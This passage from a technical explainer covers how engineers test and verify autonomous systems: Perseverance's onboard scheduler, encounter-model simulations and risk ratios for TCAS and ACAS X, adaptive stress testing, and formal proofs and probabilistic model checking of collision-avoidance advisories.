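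The measure is less useful for NMACs, which either happen or don't. It also depends on the size of rare outcomes, about which engineers usually have the least data.

A rover may also be safe where it is but have no safe way to leave. Methods for safe exploration allow a move only if the rover can reach safety afterwards. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause tested one in 2016 by simulating a rover on elevation data from Mars. The rover used nearby measurements to estimate how safe unvisited ground was, and entered it only when the estimates gave high confidence that it could get in and out safely. They proved that the method works if the terrain varies smoothly enough for nearby measurements to be informative. The crust that trapped Spirit is the sort of hazard that would violate this assumption.

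Whether a solar-powered rover can escape may also depend on its energy. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) considers a rover that has to drive out of permanent shadow near the Moon's south pole. Its planner uses dynamic programming on a grid of states, so it must round quantities such as position and energy. Rounding could make an unrecoverable state look recoverable, so the method allows conservatively for the error. The tests were simulated drives, including some from the region where NASA's LCROSS probe hit the Moon.

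### Scheduling a rover's day

The tests by Ono, Cubuktepe, Galesloot and their colleagues were also computer experiments. The planner that now schedules Perseverance's day on Mars deals with uncertainty more simply, without calculating a probability of failure.

In 2002, Bresina and colleagues described the scheduling problem in *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*. A rover's activities take uncertain amounts of time and energy, and what it can do later depends on how much of both is left. Suppose a rover does ten activities in sequence, and each is equally likely to take 20 or 40 minutes. A timetable fixed in advance has to allow 40 minutes for each, or 400 in total, although the average total is 300.

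If the durations are independent, a planner with a chance constraint that allows a 2 per cent risk of overrunning could set aside only 360 minutes, because the total would exceed that about 1 per cent of the time. But a cold morning might slow all ten activities at once, and the total could then be 400 minutes half the time. A rover that starts each activity when the previous one ends would take 300 minutes on average and would not need the probabilities, but it would still need a rule for what to drop if time ran out.

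Earlier Mars rovers used fixed timetables. Operators on Earth set the times for activities, heating and sleep, and added generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took, on average, 28 per cent less time than allocated. Margins also kept activities out of the plan. On Curiosity's sol 1170, for example, operators dropped one instrument task and shortened the weather observations because the predicted battery charge was too low (JPL, 2022). Such losses mattered more for Perseverance, which had to get more done per sol than Curiosity because it also had to collect rock samples (JPL, 2024).

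### How the On Board Planner builds a schedule

Perseverance's On Board Planner has controlled the rover's schedule since 5 October 2023. Operators send it a list of up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a period in which it may run, the resources it needs and any activities it depends on. The scheduler takes the activity with the highest priority and places it at a time that satisfies all the constraints. It then does the same for the next activity, without moving the ones it has already placed.

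This approach can miss schedules that include more activities. Suppose activities A and B each take an hour, and A may start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, but B must start at 10:00. If A has the higher priority and the scheduler places it at 10:00, there is no room for B, although moving A to 11:00 would fit both. Operators can avoid this by narrowing A's range of start times or giving B a higher priority, if they notice the problem.

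JPL accepted this weakness because the planner shares a 133 MHz processor with the rest of the flight software. A scheduler that never backtracks is also easier to analyse. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a proof that it always finishes, which shows that the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. To help with this, the developers substituted a table for a routine that searched for the right heating time by repeated approximation. The proof guarantees that the scheduler will produce a schedule, but doesn't cover the schedule's quality.

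A second program, the plan controller, adjusts the schedule during the day. If an activity ends early, the controller can start the next one sooner or let the rover sleep. If the motors are colder than expected, it can extend their heating and delay the drive. When an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than planned, the scheduler builds a new schedule from the rover's current state. By Chien's totals, the scheduler did this about 16 times per sol.

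Much of the schedule depends on the battery, which drains whenever the rover is awake. Operators set a minimum charge, a maximum charge, and a "handover" charge that must remain for the next plan. Before placing an activity, the scheduler predicts its effect on the battery, including the energy for waking up and heating. If the charge would break a limit, the scheduler must move the activity to another time or drop it. Heating takes longer at colder times of day, so the same activity may fit in the afternoon but not in the morning.

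Operators can protect the main tasks by marking other tasks as optional, to run only if there are resources to spare. They can also set a cutoff time at which the rover aborts an activity that is still running, so that it doesn't delay a later drive. If a drive requires an earlier activity to have finished, and the scheduler has to leave that activity out, it will drop the drive too. Operators can prevent this by allowing the drive to go ahead if the earlier activity has finished or was never scheduled.

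These limits apply to predicted values, so their reliability depends on the energy model and the margins that operators choose. Chien points out that a model of the risk in activity durations could warn operators when a plan is brittle, for example when a small overrun would delay a drive past its latest allowed start time. A chance constraint is one way to use such a model.

### Testing the planner

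Because the planner can change its schedule so many times a day, nobody could test every possible course of events. JPL's engineers tested individual functions and then tried them in realistic situations. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements. In one test, an engineer made an activity fail on purpose to see whether the right later activities dropped out of the schedule. The team also simulated how real plans from sols 100 to 600 would have gone under the new planner.

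The test campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved how the planner handled heating. Engineers resolved each with a software fix or a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. The number of anomalies suggests that the tests were thorough, but it can't be used to estimate how many remained. The mission then tested the planner on a near-identical rover on Earth, ran three short trials on Mars in mid-2023, and held a final rehearsal on Earth before the full switch. More than 150 staff had completed training by then.

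The difficulty of verification also influenced the design. Developers built a model that predicted how long each scheduling run would take, which would have let the rover replan more efficiently. They left it out of the flight version because they judged the gain too small to justify the extra software and testing.

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, and no anomaly had forced the mission back to the old system. The mission returned to it only as planned, for periods when the Sun blocks communication with Mars. If sols are independent, the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about one forced return in 220 sols. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) puts the total at more than 700 sols by December 2025, which lowers the limit only slightly.

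### How much more the rover gets done

The first release could save energy but not use it for extra activities the same day. Parjan and Gaines found that about 20 per cent of the saved energy was wasted because the battery had reached its upper limit. The release still helped early on, when one drive went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a whole sol for other work.

A second release let the rover use saved energy on optional activities. In an analysis of more than 300 sols, which Chien calls informal, 96 per cent of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the work that operators had directly planned. He considers it more valuable that plans end with more charge left, because the mission can then skip sols that it would otherwise spend recharging.

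*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, October 2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. Chien, Francis and Gaines also write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that idle time has fallen significantly. A gain above 10 per cent is plausible, since the earlier 7.7 per cent left out the skipped recharging sols. But any such percentage depends on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done in the same sols under a fixed timetable.

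## Simulated encounters and simulated terrain

Engineers can estimate how many collisions an avoidance system prevents by simulating the same encounters with and without it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones, and engineers need to run enough of them to see rare failures. Rover engineers do much the same with randomly generated terrain.

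### Building encounters from radar tracks

Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are rare, as Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) point out in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, so engineers don't have enough radar data to test a system on recorded encounters alone. Instead, they fit a statistical model to the recorded encounters and use it to generate millions of new ones. MITRE, a US research organisation, built the first such model in 1984 from 12 radar sites, and its simulated aircraft could manoeuvre only vertically. Later European models added horizontal motion but allowed only one manoeuvre in each dimension, so a simulated intruder that began to descend could not then climb.

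MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a replacement from nine months of US radar tracks, which more than 120 sensors recorded between December 2007 and August 2008. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the version for aircraft under air traffic control. The team merged the tracks from overlapping radars and searched them for pairs of aircraft that roughly met TCAS's test for a threat. They removed pairs flying close together on purpose, such as formations and aircraft landing on parallel runways. This left about 1,600 encounters a day.

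The model describes these encounters with a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of a few other variables. Picking each property of an encounter separately would produce unrealistic aircraft, such as ones that climb steeply while turning hard.

Lincoln Laboratory's model uses two networks. The first sets the starting conditions by picking an altitude band, then a class of airspace that is likely at that altitude, then the types of aircraft, their speeds, and their rates of climb and turn. It also picks the geometry at the point where the aircraft are closest, including their horizontal and vertical separation. The second network moves the aircraft forward one second at a time, choosing the next rates of climb and turn based on the current ones. The computer then positions the two aircraft so that they reach the chosen geometry at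 the right moment. An encounter normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest point to 10 seconds after it.

The designers also had to decide which variables should depend on which. They scored candidate networks by how likely each was to have produced the observed tracks. For the motion of aircraft without air traffic control, the best network needed 9,296 probabilities. A network with no links needed only 16 but couldn't represent any relationship between the variables, while one with every possible link needed more than 7.6 million, far too many to estimate from the data.

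Encounters with and without air traffic control need separate models because a controller affects how both aircraft move. If a controller has told one crew to turn away from the other aircraft, the two flight paths are related, and the model has to generate them together. *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* covers aircraft that fly by sight without air traffic control, or that have no transponder. Their pilots usually don't react to each other until they are close, so the model can generate each path independently. Gliders and balloons fly differently from either group and need their own models.

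### How many encounters are enough

Engineers estimate the risk ratio by counting the NMACs in the generated encounters with and without the system, but a good system leaves very few to count. If an NMAC has a small probability p in each encounter, then n encounters will produce about np of them, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

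The error depends on the number of NMACs, not directly on the number of encounters. If one encounter in 100 ends in an NMAC without the system, and the system has a risk ratio of 0.02, then one in 5,000 does with it. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 100 NMACs, and so 500,000 encounters. An error of 1 per cent requires 50 million encounters. If the probability of an NMAC were one in a billion, even a 10 per cent error would require 100 billion encounters.

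Comparing two systems takes fewer runs if both face the same encounters. Suppose that one system fails in 100 encounters and the other in 80. If they faced different encounters, the standard error of the difference would be √180, or about 13, so a difference of 20 could well be chance. But if they faced the same encounters and both failed in 75 of them, their outcomes would differ in only 30 encounters. The standard error would then be √30, or about 5.5, and the difference would be unlikely to be chance.

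Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose all NMACs come from one type of encounter, which makes up 1 per cent of the total and ends in an NMAC once in 1,000 times. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million runs to produce 100 NMACs. If the engineers make half of the simulated encounters this type, they need only 200,000. This type then appears 50 times too often, so each NMAC counts as 0.02 of one. The estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 200,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

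In general, the weight of an encounter is its probability under the encounter model divided by its probability under the sampling scheme. The method works badly if the engineers are wrong about where the danger lies. In the example, each ordinary encounter has a weight of 1.98, so a single unexpected NMAC among them would count as much as 99 of the others. Until it turned up, the estimate would look precise but be too low. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which uses the results of each round of simulations to adjust the sampling scheme for the next.

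EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) uses a simple form of the same idea. EUROCONTROL, which supports air traffic management across Europe, tested ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, before European regulators decided whether to accept it. The safety test included only encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally, because vertical advisories were very unlikely to turn the others into NMACs. Even so, the study used 9 million encounters, and running them with different equipment and pilot behaviour took about three months.

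### Required and measured risk ratios

The International Civil Aviation Organization limits the risk ratio in its standards for these systems (Annex 10, Volume IV). The limit is 0.18 if the intruder has no avoidance system, 0.32 if it has one but its pilot does not respond, and 0.04 if both pilots respond. For small drones, ASTM International's standard F3442 allows 0.18 against intruders that transmit their position and 0.30 against those that do not. The second limit is looser because the drone has to find such an intruder with its own sensors.

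TCAS meets the limits for which Katz and colleagues give figures. They cite an estimate that it reduces collision risk about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and both pilots respond. These are risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016.

A risk ratio applies only to a particular mix of encounters and pilots. In US simulations, Holland and colleagues found an overall risk ratio of 0.036 for TCAS, while EUROCONTROL found about 0.049 with European traffic. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots responded, EUROCONTROL's ratio was below 0.002, far lower than the 0.016 that Katz and colleagues cite. A fair comparison of two systems therefore tests both on the same encounters instead of taking their ratios from different studies.

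### ACAS X against TCAS in the United States

Holland and colleagues made that comparison in 2013 with an early version of ACAS X. Its risk ratio was 0.0148, 59 per cent lower than TCAS's. They also counted separately the NMACs that each system failed to prevent and those it caused by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. ACAS X had 66 per cent fewer of the first kind than TCAS and 50 per cent fewer of the second.

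The comparison of alerts used encounters recorded around busy airports. ACAS X issued 59 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS according to the paper's summary, although one passage in the text gives 50 per cent. In the New York area, where TCAS alerts often because normal traffic flies close together, the reduction was 60 per cent. ACAS X also issued 53 per cent fewer advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow.

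These results warrant some caution. The team had tuned ACAS X on encounters from the same sources, so the final test was not fully independent. The recorded encounters also came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. Such a sample can include encounters where ACAS X removes a TCAS alert, but it is unlikely to include encounters where only ACAS X would alert. This could make the reduction in alerts look larger than it is.

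### The European results

The later European study avoids much of this problem. EUROCONTROL built its encounter model from more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. To compare alerts, it selected recorded encounters in which either system issued a resolution advisory in simulation. It also looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse. The table gives four of the results, all for pilots who follow their advisories.

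| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk ratio | about 0.049 | 0.037 to 0.042 |
| Resolution advisories in recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters without an advisory to change the flight path, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
| Encounters with an unequipped intruder where the traffic advisory came less than 5 seconds before the resolution advisory, or not at all | 71 | 104 |

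Advisories fell by about 60 per cent, which agrees with the US result even though the sample was fairer. Safety improved much less than in the US study, by 16 per cent if intruders did not broadcast their position by ADS-B and 24 per cent if they did. The two studies used different traffic and versions of ACAS X, so the gap has no single obvious cause. ACAS Xa had a larger advantage over TCAS, with up to 47 per cent less risk, when both aircraft were equipped but one pilot ignored the advisory. This case matters because a substantial share of European pilots do not follow their advisories adequately.

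ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a system. EUROCONTROL simulated 6.6 million such encounters and found the difference with more than 99 per cent confidence. Many of the extra NMACs came from vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. ACAS Xa sometimes advised a crew to level off on the other side of the intruder's altitude, which brought the aircraft closer together. The added risk was small, since either system left only about 4 of every 2,280 NMACs when both aircraft were equipped. But the result shows how a better average can hide a worse result in one group of encounters.

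ACAS Xa also failed one of the original European acceptance criteria, which required an advisory in at least 95 per cent of very close encounters. It issued one in 85 per cent. In the encounters it missed, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no substantial effect on the risk of collision. Two industry working groups accepted the missing advisories in return for fewer alerts and lower risk overall. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, monitoring it in service and warning pilots that some close encounters would produce no advisory. That seems reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which failures matter, which could not be determined from the simulation alone.

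Some of the results depended on whether the encounters were recorded or generated. ACAS Xa caused 39 per cent more departures of over 300 feet from the planned flight path than TCAS did in the recorded encounters, but 24 per cent fewer in the generated ones. The results for whether it reversed its advisories more often also differed between the two sets. EUROCONTROL trusted the recorded encounters more, because generating encounters can introduce distortions. The safety results come from a closely related model and are harder to check against recorded encounters, because too few NMACs have been recorded to repeat the comparison.

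### Searching for the likeliest failure

Most randomly sampled encounters are ones that the system handles well, so engineers can instead create difficult ones on purpose. After the Überlingen collision, EUROCONTROL built a model that generates only vertical chases in which the aircraft end up at almost the same height. If one pilot did not respond, TCAS version 7.0 often failed to reverse the other aircraft's advisory in time. Version 7.1 corrected this, and in US tests on such encounters ACAS Xa had less than a third of version 7.1's risk.

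This approach requires somebody to think of the difficult case first, which in this example happened only after an accident. Adaptive stress testing automates the search for such cases. A simulated encounter depends on random events in every second, such as how sharply the intruder turns, how large the sensor errors are and whether the pilot responds. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses these events and learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest reward. It receives a large reward for an NMAC and a penalty for every unlikely event it chooses.

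The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the program can apply a penalty of −log pᵢ at each step. Among sequences that end in an NMAC, the one with the smallest total penalty is the most likely. For example, suppose one NMAC requires the pilot to be slow three times, with a probability of 0.2 each time, and another requires the pilot to be slow once and the intruder to make a rare turn with a probability of 0.01. The first has a probability of 0.008 and the second 0.002, so a successful search would return the first.

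Collision avoidance was one of the first uses of the method, according to Katz and colleagues. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, using only the simulator's random inputs and no knowledge of the system's internal state. They found NMACs in encounters with one intruder and with several, and the sequences leading to them were more likely than those random sampling found. An NMAC found this way is not necessarily a design fault, because in some encounters no advisory would have helped. Engineers have to examine each sequence and decide whether a different advisory would have prevented the NMAC.

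The search also does not estimate the overall risk. In the example above, an NMAC might happen in 100 other ways, each with a probability of 0.001. Together they would be more than twelve times as likely as the sequence the search returned. Adaptive stress testing is therefore more useful to designers looking for problems to fix than to regulators who need to know how safe the resulting system is.

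### Generated terrain for a rover

A rover simulation uses a map of randomly scattered rocks in place of an intruder aircraft. The engineer chooses how much of the ground the rocks cover, generates many maps, and counts how often the planner gets the rover to its goal. A realistic test also has to include wheel slip and camera images, as in the ENav simulator that Toupet and colleagues built.

The number of maps limits what such trials can establish. In the comparison of safety checks described earlier, the rover with ACE failed on at most one of the 20 maps where rocks covered 15 per cent of the ground. If there was one failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, which is too wide to predict how often Perseverance would get stuck because it could not find a path. Estimating a failure rate of 1 per cent to within a tenth of its value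 would take about 10,000 maps.

These failures also differ from an NMAC, because the rover only loses time. A high success rate therefore shows mainly that a planner isn't too cautious. To show that the planner is safe, testers have to count separately how often the rover tilts too far or hits a rock, and this count depends heavily on how realistic the simulation is. In the tests of ACE by itself, the simulated rover exceeded its calculated limits only after the team added camera errors. A simulator that treats all ground as firm would never reproduce the crust that trapped Spirit, however many maps it generated.

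### Behaviour missing from the model

Simulating more encounters reduces sampling error but does not correct mistakes in the encounter model. EUROCONTROL's 9 million safety encounters come from a model based on 22,876 recorded ones. If those recordings lack some kind of behaviour, the generated encounters will probably lack it too.

Kochenderfer and colleagues removed encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground from the US recordings, partly because TCAS issues no resolution advisories there. The Potomac collision happened below that height, so Lincoln Laboratory had to reconstruct it separately. A good risk ratio from the general model was therefore no evidence about encounters like it. Above 1,000 feet, the model includes the airspace around airports but not the usual paths of aircraft taking off and landing. *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* describes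 a newer model built to include them.

The generated flight paths are supposed to show what happens without an avoidance system, but many of the recorded aircraft carried TCAS, so the recordings may also include manoeuvres made in response to its advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from the radar data which pilots were following an advisory, so they left these manoeuvres in. They expected little bias, because US pilots responded fairly rarely and often manoeuvred anyway after seeing the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL removed the effects of advisories, which were recorded in some of its data.

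Simulated pilots are another weak point, because the standard pilot in these tests responds to every first advisory after five seconds. Other tests give pilots a fixed chance of responding, but Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that treating all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are less likely to respond. Suppose that pilots ignore 20 per cent of advisories on average, but 35 per cent in the most dangerous encounters. If every ignored advisory in those encounters led to an NMAC, a simulation that used the average would predict 20 NMACs per 100 advisories there instead of 35. Londner and Moss used radar recordings of TCAS encounters to build a model in which the chance of a response depends on the encounter.

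Equipment can fail in ways that simulations of the advisory logic do not cover. EUROCONTROL tested ACAS Xa's choice of advisories on encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, but engineers had tested its tracking software on only tens of thousands of hours of data. EUROCONTROL points to two recent tracking faults in TCAS equipment that were missed in careful testing. Finding and correcting them took more than a year.

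Traffic also changes. Air traffic controllers in Maastricht told EUROCONTROL that, since the previous European models were built, aircraft have begun to fly higher, descend at more varied speeds and follow fewer fixed routes. The US model contains hardly any drones. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected it to need updates as new aircraft and procedures arrived, based partly on predictions where there was no data yet.

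Even if the model were perfect, a simulation could not rule out a failure that it had not sampled. By the 3/n rule, 10 million independent encounters without a certain kind of failure give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 3 in 10 million on the probability of that failure per encounter. At the 1,600 encounters a day in the US radar data, a failure at that rate would happen about once every six years.

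## Mathematical proofs about collision avoidance logic

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure in every case that its assumptions allow, because it treats quantities such as height and speed as symbols instead of trying one number at a time. It therefore covers the infinitely many such cases that fall between simulated encounters. The result is a worst-case bound, like the one that ACE calculates for a rover's wheels. For aircraft, researchers have proved when an advisory is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and then checked whether ACAS X issues such advisories.

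### A model of flight and decisions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, use a hybrid model, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions. The two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, and the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate. The model then repeats three steps any number of times:

1. The avoidance system keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that meets a safety condition.
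2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory.
3. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time, according to the equations of motion.

The theorem is that if the safety condition holds at the start, no sequence of these steps leads to an NMAC. The proof, which resembles mathematical induction, shows that there can be no NMAC when the condition holds, and that the condition still holds after each round of steps. A program called KeYmaera X checked the proof, which protects against algebra mistakes but not against a wrong model.

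A pilot can comply with an advisory in many ways. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, then climb at least that fast. The theorem covers every flight path that meets these minimums.

### Where a climb is certain to work

The simplest case has a level ownship, a level intruder straight ahead, and a pilot who responds at once. Let v be the climb rate in the advisory and a the minimum acceleration. A pilot who does only the minimum reaches v after v/a seconds. From then on, the height gained after t seconds is

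vt − v²/(2a).

The second term is the height lost by not climbing at the full rate from the start. If v is 25 feet per second and a is about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches its climb rate in about 3 seconds and the loss is 39 feet.

An NMAC requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally. If they are r feet apart and closing at s feet per second, they come that close at time t₁ = (r − 500)/s. By then the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder. Since it keeps climbing, it is enough to check this moment. If the intruder starts h feet above the ownship, and t₁ is at least v/a, the advisory is safe when

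vt₁ − v²/(2a) > h + 100.

For two aircraft at the same height, this gives 25t₁ − 39 > 100, or t₁ > 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the intruder must be at least 5,000 feet away when the pilot receives the advisory. A pilot who climbs harder than the minimum will be higher still, so one inequality covers infinitely many flight paths.

If the pilot stays level for 5 seconds before complying, the required time rises from 5.6 to 10.6 seconds. But the full model lets the pilot manoeuvre the wrong way during the delay. If the pilot accelerates downward at g/2, the ownship would be 200 feet lower after 5 seconds and descending at 80 feet per second. Recovering raises the required time to about 45 seconds, longer than the 40 seconds covered by the development version of the ACAS X table that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such a pilot may be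 unrealistic.

The theory for head-on encounters also covers other encounters, provided that neither aircraft turns. If their straight paths would take the aircraft past each other at a horizontal distance of n feet, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of √(500² − n²) feet instead of 500. For example, if n = 300, the radius is 400 feet.

### Checking the table

The proof covers advisories in general, so the next step was to check whether ACAS X meets its condition. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first checked a July 2014 version of the table in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They examined 4,461,600 head-on states in which the system had not yet issued an advisory. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the table's choice failed the condition. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for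 any advisory to be guaranteed to work, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

In one counterexample, the advisory itself leads to the NMAC. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet above it and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical rates, the ownship climbs 660 feet and the intruder descends 500, so the ownship passes 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the ownship levels off about 70 feet above its starting height. The intruder descends to 100 feet above that same height, so they pass about 30 feet apart.

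The developers had already found this behaviour through simulation and were correcting it in a later version. They regarded many of the other counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens it if the danger grows. This approach fails a condition that requires the first advisory to be safe for ever, even when there is plenty of time to change the advisory.

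Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They calculate the lowest and highest positions that the ownship could reach while following a first advisory, such as "climb". The first advisory is safeable if the strongest climb from the lowest position or the strongest descent from the highest position would avoid an NMAC.

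They then examined the next version of the table at all 648 billion states for which it stores values, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. With the original condition, each combination had around 15 billion counterexamples. The table below gives some results for the weaker condition. The two delays are the times at which the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories, and "free acceleration" is how hard the pilot may manoeuvre before complying.

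| Delays | Free acceleration | Counterexamples | States with no advisory proved safeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 s | almost none | 266 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 and 7 s | almost none | 32 million | 11.6 billion |
| 0 and 1 s | up to g/2 | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 and 7 s | up to g/2 | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

In the first two rows, a slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples, but this is not an improvement. A state counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory would have met the condition. With a slower pilot, more states have no such advisory, so they move to the last column. The counts also can't be read as probabilities, because the table gives equal space to common encounters and to ones that almost never happen.

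In one of these counterexamples, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second, so they will spend seven seconds within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The ownship then cannot get away from the intruder, because the strongest advisory available is a descent at 2,500 feet per minute. An initial "climb" or "do not descend" would have left it a way to avoid the intruder. The team turned cases like this into short test encounters and gave them to the ACAS X designers.

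This work did not prove that ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because they checked only the stored states, not the values interpolated between them, and assumed exact measurements. The comparison also left out the online costs. Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Engineers can still use the proved regions to check a new table without repeating the proof, because the regions' formulas contain symbols for the delay, acceleration and climb rate.

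### An intruder that also makes choices

A real intruder may change its climb rate or turn, often because its pilot is also trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft. The ownship wins if it avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does. They assume that the intruder may happen to make the worst possible choices, not that it wants to collide.

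In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder can accelerate up or down by at most c, and can change its acceleration at any time. ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration, so the ownship has to choose its own acceleration without knowing the intruder's. The winning strategy after a "climb" advisory is to accelerate upwards at a + c, where a is again the minimum for compliance. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at c, the ownship's upward acceleration relative to it is still a. The ownship therefore does at least as well as it would against an intruder with a constant climb rate, and the same safe region applies.

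The ownship must be able to accelerate harder than the intruder to be sure of escaping it. The required acceleration can exceed what ACAS X assumes pilots will use, which is g/4 for a first advisory and g/3 for a strengthened one. For example, if the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the ownship needs g/4 + g/8 = 3g/8.

In the simplest version, the ownship must also keep accelerating at c after reaching the required climb rate, in case the intruder does the same. With c = g/8, this would add about 4,800 feet per minute to its climb rate over 20 seconds, far more than an airliner could sustain. A more detailed version lets the ownship stop accelerating and respond when the relative climb rate leaves a set range, assuming it detects the change in time.

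In the earlier model, every compliant response by the ownship's pilot is safe, whereas the game guarantees only that a safe response always exists, but the pilot has to choose it. The game result therefore covers more intruder behaviour but fewer of the pilot's possible responses. At Überlingen, for example, it could cover the 757, whose intruder descended unexpectedly, if the manoeuvres stayed within the assumed limits, but it would not cover the Tupolev, whose pilot disobeyed the advisory.

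Another version allows the intruder to change the horizontal closing speed, but not to turn round and chase the ownship. Cleaveland and colleagues had not yet combined horizontal manoeuvres with later changes of advisory. The proofs grow quickly as the models become more realistic. The proof for a single advisory and a non-manoeuvring intruder took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check, while the proof for later advisories and a vertically manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and more than 23 minutes.

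### Calculating the probability of failure

A failed worst-case proof does not show how likely an NMAC is, because a state may fail the condition due to a manoeuvre that almost no pilot would make. Probabilistic model checking calculates this likelihood. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou) studied how such methods could be applied to ACAS X.

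Once the table has fixed the system's choice in every state, only chance determines what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The checker can then work backwards from the closest approach, much as dynamic programming does, but without choosing actions. If Pₖ(s) is the probability of an NMAC from state s with k steps left, then

Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) Pₖ₋₁(s′),

where T is the transition probability under the chosen advisory. In the small example used earlier to explain the ACAS X table, a level start with two steps left leads to an NMAC only if the aircraft are still level after both climbs. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/4, which matches the one in 16 given there.

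The same method works for other events. In the example, the policy advises a second climb if the ownship is level with the intruder or one step above it, which happens with probability 3/4. Engineers can calculate how often a policy prolongs or reverses an advisory, as well as how often it fails. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) computes the probabilities of such events for a model of aircraft flight and ACAS X, and finds the most likely sequences of states leading to them.

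Unlike a simulation, this calculation has no sampling error, so an event with a probability of one in a billion needs no more runs than a common one. But it requires a finite set of states, so heights and speeds must be rounded to a grid, and its results depend on the probabilities in the model. Jeannin and colleagues object that von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed an MDP based on the one behind ACAS X, and so inherited many of its assumptions. If both models underestimate how often intruders level off, the analysis will not reveal the error. Cleaveland and colleagues also find it implausible that an intruder moves at random, and their worst-case model does not assume this.

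### What researchers have proved about rover software

Most of this work on rovers has involved looking for faults in the software. *Mars Code* (2014), by Gerard Holzmann of JPL, describes how engineers checked Curiosity's flight code, which has about three million lines, mostly in C, and runs more than 100 tasks in parallel. The team regularly used static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it and flags likely errors, such as reading a variable before it has been set. Static analysis can check code that tests rarely reach, but it also misses some errors and raises false alarms.

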